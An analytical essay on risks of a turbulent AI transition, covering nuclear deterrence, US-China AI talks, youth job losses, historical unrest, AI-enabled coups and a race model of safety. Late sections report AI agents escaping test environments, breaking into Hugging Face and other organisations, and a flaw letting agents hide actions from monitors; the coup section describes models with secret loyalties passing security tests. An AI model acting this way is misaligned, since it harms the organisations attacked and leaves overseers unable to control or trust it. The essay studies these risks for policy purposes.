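The possibility of nuclear retaliation is the main reason to doubt that a lead in AI would let any state dominate another great power. If AI cannot remove that possibility, the trailing state has much less to fear, and so much less reason to attack. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani conclude that AI is unlikely to prevent retaliation reliably, whether by helping an attacker find and destroy every enemy launcher, paralyse the enemy's command system, or shoot down the missiles that remained.

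AI can pick out faint patterns in data, but it needs sensors that can gather the data. Submarines are hard to find because the sea is vast and noisy, and a navy can add decoys and more noise. Mobile missile launchers can hide in tunnels or among ordinary lorries. Command systems have backups and do not depend on the public internet. Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders; every British missile submarine, for example, carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Missile defences must distinguish warheads from cheap decoys within minutes. The defender can also use AI in each of these contests.

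A first strike would also need to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons able to reach the attacker, and the strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there is nearly a one in ten chance that at least one survives. But the outcomes would not be independent. A single mistake about how submarines hide could spare a whole fleet, and one American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each.

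Nobody could test such an attack beforehand. An air force can practise against a model of an enemy base, but it cannot rehearse destroying silos, submarines and communications at the same time while the enemy tries to deceive it. AI simulations could not fully replace a real test, since nobody has data from a nuclear war between great powers. A leader who ordered the attack would therefore have to rely on an AI's estimate, and could lose several cities if it were wrong.

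Armed forces, like factories, adopt new technology slowly. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2023) that general-purpose technologies such as electricity take decades to transform military power. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that major American weapons programmes take almost twelve years on average to deliver even an initial capability. A new AI model may design a better undersea sensor in an afternoon, but a navy would still have to build and deploy thousands of them.

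Slow adoption spreads the power shift over more years, which leaves more room for bargaining. But it also leaves a long period in which everyone knows that one country has the better AI and that its armed forces have not yet benefited from it. A rival that expected the shift to come eventually would see this as the best time to attack.

### Short windows of vulnerability

Those who still expect AI to threaten deterrence reply that the threat need not be permanent. A new way of tracking submarines might work for a year before the other navy learned to defeat it. In ordinary times, measures and countermeasures develop slowly enough that neither side gets far ahead. At ten times the usual pace of progress, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary military research, and the leading state might briefly have an advantage it had never had before.

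The need to build sensors and weapons limits how often this could happen. Software is the most likely exception. During the war in Ukraine, both armies have changed the software of drones and jamming equipment within weeks. A cyberattack on a command network could become possible as soon as a new AI model found the right flaw. The attacker would still have to reach isolated and duplicated systems, but might disrupt them for a few hours without needing a new fleet.

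If the trailing state's leaders suspect, even wrongly, that they could lose their weapons in a surprise attack, they may order their forces to launch on the first warning of one or allow more commanders to fire without permission. Either step makes an accidental war more likely. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also worry about such responses, so their confidence in deterrence does not imply that the AI race is safe. They are more persuasive about whether a deliberate first strike would succeed than about whether frightened governments would stay calm.

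Specialists remain divided over whether advanced AI would provoke a war between great powers. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors the means of destruction, and whether the worst danger comes from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody knows who is ahead. Nuclear deterrence offers the least protection in a crisis that begins by accident during that period.

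### Official contacts between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss such accidents. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two countries would hold formal talks on AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first talks took place in September during a round of trade negotiations. On 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely except that the American account uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese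 one uses "AI".

Such a channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. If agents did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had ordered an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says the two governments would likely use the channel for this kind of intrusion. He adds that each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

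They had not published any such threshold by mid-November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the talks, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

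Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese account said only that AI should remain under human control and mentioned no limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or just the operation as a whole. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower but clearer agreement that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

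Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the new understanding would work. Even a precise version would reduce the risk of accidents more than the risk of preventive war, since a human leader can still order a preventive attack. The understanding might also be hard to keep during a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces hope AI will let them decide faster than their enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever it recommends.

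The United States and China also hold talks about more familiar dangers. Their military officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) adds that the two presidents agreed to draw up a plan for "strategic stability". If that plan eventually covered AI and nuclear forces together, it could address the fears that might motivate a preventive attack.

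So far the two governments have agreed on nothing that would slow a shift of power or make the leading country's promises more believable. The United States is trying to preserve its lead, and on 16 November it tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, has said the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations now allow. He also thinks China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. That belief makes an agreement to stop harder to reach, but it also gives China a reason to keep competing peacefully. A preventive attack would become more tempting if China's leaders lost that belief.

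The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, and officials were preparing it within the framework of the trade talks, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. Disputes unrelated to AI could therefore disrupt the dialogue. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports new disputes over sanctions and rare minerals ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. China has broken off security talks over other disputes before. It suspended several military channels in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and halted talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island.

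## Economic disruption, unrest and seizures of power within states

The AI transition could also go badly inside a country that is not under attack. The argument is that if AI puts people out of work or concentrates wealth, those who lose out may riot or vote for extremists. Institutions could then fail, or somebody could seize power, and the damage could last. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for economists looking for research topics, makes most of this argument. It says that unemployment causes suffering now, but could also destabilise a political system and lead to a lasting totalitarian regime.

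A sequence of steps can be unlikely even if each step is plausible. If each of these four steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a one in sixteen chance. But somebody could also seize power without any unrest beforehand, so later steps could still happen even if an earlier one is unlikely.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

The best evidence of displacement so far concerns people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in the sample each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, a rating of how many of an occupation's tasks language models could take over or speed up.

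The sample showed no mass displacement of workers. Employment in it grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

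Firms mostly adjusted by hiring fewer beginners rather than by dismissing people or cutting base pay. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks the same kind of data monthly, showed in its October 2026 update that the declines among young workers had deepened, with faint signs of the same pattern up to age 34.

AI is a plausible cause because the declines appear mainly in occupations where people have AI do tasks outright rather than help with them. Beginners also bring mostly what they learned from textbooks and written procedures, which language models reproduce well, while their older colleagues know things that nobody has written down. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged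 somewhat before ChatGPT.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) think it is a mistake to attribute the declines to AI. One rival explanation is the sharp rise in interest rates, which slowed hiring at about the time ChatGPT appeared. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain why beginners in exposed jobs did so much worse. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. The critics have a better case on timing. With the fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and according to the dashboard, the earlier ones were largely due to causes other than AI.

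The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young Americans without degrees as well as among young graduates, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. AI is therefore unlikely to explain the generally weak job market for young people, though it could be making things worse in a few professions.

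Data on individual firms seem to contradict the Stanford results. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs. Among the firms that spent most on AI, entry-level employment grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. This is hard to interpret because firms that are already expanding can afford to spend more on AI. A firm that adopts AI may also take customers from competitors, which then hire fewer people, so overall employment could fall even if it rises at every firm that uses AI heavily.

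General figures on young people's employment in 2026 are mixed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that 5.6% of recent American graduates were unemployed in the second quarter and 42% were underemployed. Yet employers surveyed in the spring planned to hire 5.6% more graduates than the year before, whereas the previous autumn they had planned to hire 2.4% fewer. In the euro area, youth unemployment was 15.1%, slightly above its 2023 average, and the European Central Bank said there was not yet enough evidence to blame AI.

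New jobs may take longer to appear than old ones take to vanish. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues this from American records since 1978, which separate employment at existing firms from employment at each later wave of new firms. If many of the new jobs arise at firms that do not exist yet, a sample that follows the same firms for five years will show the losses better than the gains. Demand for work can also rise when the work becomes cheaper, which is why *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) warns against treating exposure to AI as a forecast of job losses.

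The employment data support a modest effect on a small group, workers aged 22 to 25, who held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford sample when ChatGPT appeared. Unrest is also less likely for now because the losses come from people not being hired. Workers whose factory closes know each other and often have a union, while people who were never hired have no workplace in common. Tilly would expect such connections to matter more than how unhappy people are.

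### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Some of the evidence for a link between machines and violence comes from the Swing riots in rural England. Farm labourers had traditionally spent the winter threshing (beating grain loose from its husks), which supplied up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. The riots comprised more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities between 1830 and 1832.

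Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused unrest. They searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for the machines in 9,674 parishes and compared the results with records of unrest. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of parishes without one.

This comparison could mislead, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay soil reduced the number of machines for reasons unrelated to how rebellious the labourers were. Parishes with more clay had fewer riots after 1830, though they had been about as peaceful as other parishes before.

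By this method, each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more incidents, while the average parish had only 0.3. The effect of each actual machine was probably smaller, because most machines are missing from the sources. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in advertisements for the machines. If the sources recorded one machine in nine everywhere, 6.5 incidents per recorded machine would mean roughly 0.7 per actual machine.

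The effect depended on whether labourers had other ways to support themselves. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the association between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The association was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to graze a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth regard these comparisons as suggestive, because they could not use the soil method within such small groups.

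The Swing riots of 1830 show that unrest can follow a technology that takes decades to spread. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, and it began to spread quickly only after 1810. The riots also had other causes. Enclosure had already impoverished the people who rioted, the summer had been wet and the harvest poor, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that AI will also take decades to spread, but that would not rule out unrest.

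This case is an uncertain guide to the effects of AI. Threshing machines took away the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most English counties and created hardly any skilled jobs in return. AI has done nothing comparable so far. Systems able to do nearly all office work would be a closer match, especially if displaced workers had no equivalent of the manufacturing towns to move to.

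### Elections after financial crises

Economic shocks can also change who governs. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, collected the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014 and compared them with the dates of systemic banking crises. Their figures for extremist parties begin in 1919. Far-right parties won about 6% of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. When the study instead followed each country from the start of a recession and allowed for growth and inflation, the far-right vote rose by about 30%. (That is a proportion, not percentage points: a party with 10% of the vote would reach 13%.)

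The far left made no comparable gain. Protests increased, and after the Second World War, crises also led to smaller government majorities and more divided parliaments. These changes made governing harder for whichever party was in power.

Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect. To check whether banking crises had larger political effects only because they were deeper, Funke and colleagues compared them with severe slumps without a banking crisis, in which output per person fell by an average of 5.8% a year. The political effects of those slumps were much weaker. This counts against the view that mass unemployment causes extremism more or less automatically. Perhaps voters are more forgiving of a slump that seems to be nobody's fault than of one they blame on bankers and the politicians who rescued them.

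If so, the politics of AI will depend on whom people hold responsible. People who lose their jobs to AI can easily identify who benefits, since a few well-known companies with very rich owners sell the systems. Resentment could follow the pattern of a banking crisis even if the economy grew. Nobody has data on this, because no previous technology has displaced office workers on such a scale. AI could also lead to an actual banking crisis if investors lost confidence in AI companies and their losses brought down banks. The historical pattern might then apply, but because AI had earned too little rather than because it had replaced human workers.

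### Hostility towards AI

People can blame AI for their troubles whether or not economists agree. Many recent graduates told NPR in August 2026 that AI was making jobs harder to find. The three economists in the same report disagreed about how large the effect was, but all expected a major change in employment. They had signed an open letter the previous month warning of a huge economic transformation.

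In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. By December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a national moratorium on new data centres, which many local campaigns have opposed over electricity, water and noise.

Such campaigns are ordinary democratic politics, and they could even reduce turbulence by slowing the spread of AI until laws are updated to deal with it. The danger would come from a sudden change in the public mood. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers within twenty years, but only 28% expected a major impact on their own jobs. Many people may therefore have made no preparations, and a government that takes their calm for consent could misjudge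 how they would react if their own jobs were affected.

### Coups that need few supporters

Riots and extremist votes do not in themselves give anyone lasting control of a state. Anyone who seizes power needs thousands of people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In March 1920, soldiers and nationalist politicians occupied Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. Senior civil servants refused to carry out their orders, a general strike shut down the city, and the new government gave up within days. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament.

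*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that one person. This obedience might even look like good engineering, since armies want equipment that follows orders. A coup would then need no conspirators among the troops, and a strike by the remaining officials would disrupt very little.

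Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider systems with secret loyalties. The head of an AI company, or an employee with enough access, could train a model to pass every security test and later act on that person's behalf. If companies used that model to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. A small group could also gain power by keeping the best systems to itself. With exclusive use of AI for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, it might outmatch a government that still relied on human staff.

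All of this requires systems far more dependable than today's, and some of it requires machines as well as software. Armed forces take years to introduce new equipment, so a government could replace its censors and tax inspectors long before its infantry. In the meantime, a would-be dictator would still need soldiers, though perhaps fewer, and could use AI surveillance to identify those likely to refuse orders.

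Disorder would make it easier for a leader to seize power. It would give the leader a respectable reason to deploy automated police quickly, before anyone had checked whose orders they would follow in a constitutional dispute. A legislature that could not keep up with events might hand its decisions to the executive. Resistance would weaken too. After months of riots, many citizens would accept almost anyone who restored order, and the authorities could present a protest against the takeover as more rioting. Soldiers unsure which government is lawful are also more likely to obey whoever gives the orders.

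However, a coup can happen without a crisis, and conspirators with secretly loyal AI systems might prefer a calm period, when nobody was inspecting them. The danger of AI-enabled coups therefore only partly supports the claim that turbulence raises the risk of catastrophe. In a country whose institutions had kept pace with AI, laws would require military AI to refuse illegal orders, independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and several suppliers would provide the systems so that no single one could betray the state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend such measures. If they worked, the speed of the technology would matter much less, and failure to adopt them in time would be a form of turbulence even in a country without unrest.

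### An economy that no longer needs most people

An essay by the Oxford economist Carvalho describes how power might become concentrated without a coup. It presents this as a "tail risk", an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and contrasts it with the milder view that AI will lower some wages and displace some workers.

In one scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from many ordinary rules, which helps those companies buy up others. Energy, logistics and other industries gradually become part of a parallel economy, mainly in the United States and China. Because AI matters for national security, the largest firms become partners of the state. They can then harm a disfavoured company or a whole country by cutting off access to systems it cannot do without.

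The next stage resembles the coup scenario. Owners of capital have always needed workers, and states have needed taxpayers and soldiers. Carvalho argues that industrial countries built welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolution. If machines do the work and the fighting, the rich have less to fear from everyone else and less reason to pay for schools or pensions. In the most extreme case Carvalho imagines, elites see no reason for the rest of the population to exist.

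A feedback loop would also speed this up. People may stop acquiring skills if they expect AI to outdo them, and AI would then overtake humans partly because humans were getting worse. The Go champion Lee Sedol, for example, retired after losing to a machine. But other Go players studied the machine's moves and improved, and in 2023 one of them beat a leading program by exploiting its weaknesses.

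Carvalho acknowledges that the early part of the story depends on a few companies keeping a large lead. Kapoor and Narayanan observed that rivals tend to match the best models within months. If that continues, AI may be too cheap and too widely available for anyone to control the economy by withholding it. Workers would still lose bargaining power, though, because they are no better off if many competing companies offer AI that can replace them than if a monopoly does.

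*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* compares this prospect with the "resource curse". In some countries that live off oil or minerals, a small elite takes the revenue and has little need to answer to the public. If AI mostly replaced labour, almost all income might go to owners of capital, and many more countries could become like these. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remained one. This suggests that a country has a better chance of keeping its institutions if it settles who will share in new wealth before the wealth arrives.

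For the same reason, turbulence could matter in Carvalho's scenario even though the scenario might unfold calmly. Striking, withholding taxes and refusing to serve give citizens leverage only while somebody needs their work, money and service. If riots and constitutional crises take up those years, citizens may lose the chance to secure their rights before that leverage is gone.

### How far this falls short of existential catastrophe

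Most of the well-documented harms are temporary. The army put down the Swing riots, a special commission passed 252 death sentences, and a period of political reform followed. Funke and colleagues found, according to Cohen-Setton's summary of their work, that most political effects of financial crises fade after about five years. After ten years, the far-right vote and the size of government majorities no longer differ clearly from their historical average, and only the increase in the number of parties seems to last.

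An average can hide extreme cases, however, such as Germany's. The Nazi party won 18.3% of the vote in 1930, more than 30% in both elections of 1932, and over 40% in March 1933. Germany then had no free election until after the war. The world recovered because other countries defeated the regime. A dictatorship that took over one country during the AI transition would also face foreign rivals, and eventually the death of its leader. It would be an existential catastrophe only if it spread over most of the world or outlasted every source of opposition. AI surveillance and automated armies might make this possible, but the historical studies provide no evidence that they would.

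Unrest might do more harm indirectly, by weakening governments while technology is changing quickly. Five years of thin majorities after a banking crisis is a minor problem in ordinary circumstances, but at the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a divided parliament would have to deal with about fifty years' worth of new technology in that time. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described this polarisation pathway. Domestic unrest seems more likely to lead to catastrophe this way than through a world dictatorship, because this pathway requires only that existing dangers get worse.

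### Safety nets and income guarantees

Supporting people who lose their jobs is the most obvious way to keep job losses from leading to unrest. In an article by the American Economic Association, Voth concludes from the case of threshing machines that technology can make a society richer, but the society needs a working welfare system to compensate the losers and so keep the peace. England already had the Poor Laws, which paid relief in every parish, but the system was under growing strain by 1830 and evidently did not satisfy the people who burned the barns. A programme designed for an occasional bad winter may fail when a whole occupation disappears.

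A universal basic income would pay everyone a regular sum whether or not they worked. It suits uncertain times because officials would not need to decide which workers had lost their jobs to AI, a question that economists with millions of payroll records cannot settle. In the best-known recent American trial, which Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a little over an hour less each week than people who received $50 a month. This suggests that a guaranteed income would not make most people stop working, but it is weak evidence about unrest, because the recipients lived in a normal economy and had not lost their occupations.

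The election results give another reason for doubt. Deep slumps without banking crises did not produce the same extremism, which suggests that lost income was not its main cause. Money may not be enough for people who believe that somebody cheated them or that they no longer have any standing. Near the manufacturing towns, the prospect of other work seems to have kept labourers from rioting. Retraining and help with moving could offer a similar prospect while other jobs exist, but not if AI takes over most occupations at once.

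Carvalho argues that once elites no longer need workers, they have no incentive to support a basic income. This makes it important to legislate early, but a law passed while workers have power can lapse once they lose it. People who depend on a monthly payment from the state are also easy to coerce, since the state can threaten to stop paying. Giving citizens shares in AI companies might be somewhat safer, since courts protect property as well as benefits, but a government that controlled the courts and an automated police force could take either away. Carvalho therefore emphasises preventing concentration, and proposes that competition authorities limit economic control as well as protect consumers, that countries outside the United States develop their own AI, and that some legislators be ordinary citizens chosen by lot.

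This example uses invented numbers to compare safety nets with protection against coups. Suppose severe unrest has a 20% chance of occurring, the chance that somebody seizes power is 5% if it occurs and 2% if it doesn't, and a quarter of seizures prove permanent. The chance of a seizure is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.6%, and the chance of a permanent one is 0.65%. A generous safety net that halved the chance of unrest would lower the chance of a permanent seizure to about 0.58%. Audits and rules for military AI that halved the chance of a seizure, with or without unrest, would lower it to about 0.33%.

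The comparison would change if unrest made a seizure twenty times as likely instead of two and a half times. It also leaves out the main benefits of a safety net, which are that fewer people become poor and governments can give more attention to other dangers. Even with generous unemployment benefits, a government worried about permanent dictatorship would still need to decide whom its automated soldiers obey.

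## How haste weakens the safe development of AI

Rules about whom automated soldiers should obey depend on the machines reliably obeying somebody. Developers cannot guarantee this even for today's systems. Making a system reliable takes time, because engineers have to test it, watch how it behaves in use and correct the faults they find. A turbulent transition could leave less time for this work, either because developers are competing or because problems arise faster than the people responsible can handle them.

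Bostrom and colleagues think a race between developers could lead companies to invest less in safety research, or to refuse to wait for control methods to be installed and tested. Even if the research succeeds, companies may reject methods that make a system slower or more expensive to run, since a safe system that costs twice as much to run may lose its customers to an unsafe one.

### A model of the race

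*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

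A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

Suppose there are five teams, *μ* is 2, *e* is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All five begin with a safety of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ *μ*, or 0.005. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* = 0.8, so the team gains 0.004 on average. The cut also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster in the one case in five where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.002. The cut therefore raises its expected payoff overall, and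 the other teams reason the same way. They keep cutting until safety reaches 0.4, where the gain from a further cut of 0.01 has also fallen to 0.002. The chance of disaster is then 60%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.08, compared with 0.2 if all five had kept to complete safety.

In general, the teams settle at *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), where *n* is the number of teams, or at complete safety if this is 1 or more. With only two teams, each wins half the time, so a team's carelessness is more likely to matter and neither gains by being less safe. The table gives the chance of disaster for *μ* = 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

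| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals and more enmity between them usually make the race more dangerous, and so, less obviously, does more knowledge of how capable the teams are. A team that knows it is strong expects to win anyway, so cutting corners mainly adds risk, but a team that knows it is weak loses little by being careless because it seldom wins. Sometimes every team is weak, and then the winner is likely to have been careless.

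When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to lower its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, which would make winning worth *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team has no reason to challenge as long as *s* is no more than *Δ* ÷ *e*. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can set its safety no higher than 0.3 without prompting a challenge, and it would need a lead of 1 to be completely safe.

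Both patterns have exceptions. If *μ* and *e* are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when two teams know only their own capabilities, but 67% when they also know each other's. More competitors can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

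### What the model leaves out

The model does not include speed. A race lasting fifty years would have the same equilibrium as one lasting five, so the model supports a claim about competition and only indirectly one about turbulence. Turbulence could still change the model's parameters. A breakdown of trust would raise *e*, and a sudden discovery that let outsiders catch up would increase *n* or shrink the leader's advantage. A government that kept up with the technology could end the race to the bottom by enforcing complete safety on every team, because no team would then lose its place by being careful.

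Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some simplifications in their model. Real teams have vague information about each other, dislike some rivals more than others, and cannot be sure how safe their own systems are. Real races also develop over time. The model has one winner and one chance of disaster, whereas AI companies release a series of systems and can learn from failures that fall well short of catastrophe.

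Readers in a discussion headed *ai arms race* on the forum LessWrong suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that safety can help a product work. Few businesses, for example, would buy an AI agent that attacks other companies. But customers only punish faults they can see, so a system that behaves well in every test and badly in rare circumstances might sell well until those circumstances arise.

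Armstrong and colleagues thought that teams in 2013 were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. That assumption has become less realistic, since by 2026 companies were publishing test results with every new model. This puts them closer to the public-information case, which in the paper's model is almost always more dangerous than ignorance.

### Agents that left their test environments

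A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 provides some evidence about safety under pressure. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

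Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but neither evaluator had verified this.

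These incidents show that oversight was failing, but not that haste was the reason. The Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic breaches happened during tests of what the models could do. A company that skipped such tests would have had fewer incidents to report but might have been less safe. More capable agents may also find gaps that careful engineers would miss even without time pressure.

OpenAI's September pause produced better evidence of haste. While training was paused, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including ways to reach the internet and to communicate with agents that should have been isolated. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.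 Because such a short search uncovered serious weaknesses, OpenAI could probably have found them earlier by giving the work higher priority.

### Promises and pauses

The effect of competition is easier to see in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the race model with public information, a self-interested team does best by following almost exactly this rule, taking only as many precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic could fairly reply that if only the more careful companies pause, the less careful ones will take the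 lead. But that pressure is what makes the race dangerous, and Anthropic has acknowledged it in a written policy.

Other decisions that year, by contrast, delayed training or release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and moved resources to safety. Reuters reported that, after the September pause, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January.

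Anthropic said that no safety incident had caused its delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, which Anthropic said it might extend if it was not satisfied by January.

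These pauses are hard to reconcile with a simple race model, in which any company that slows down alone acts against its own interest. OpenAI and Anthropic were close rivals, yet each accepted some delay. Alarm can evidently lead to restraint as well as haste. Fear of lawsuits, new laws or a ruined reputation may also have contributed, and the model leaves these out.

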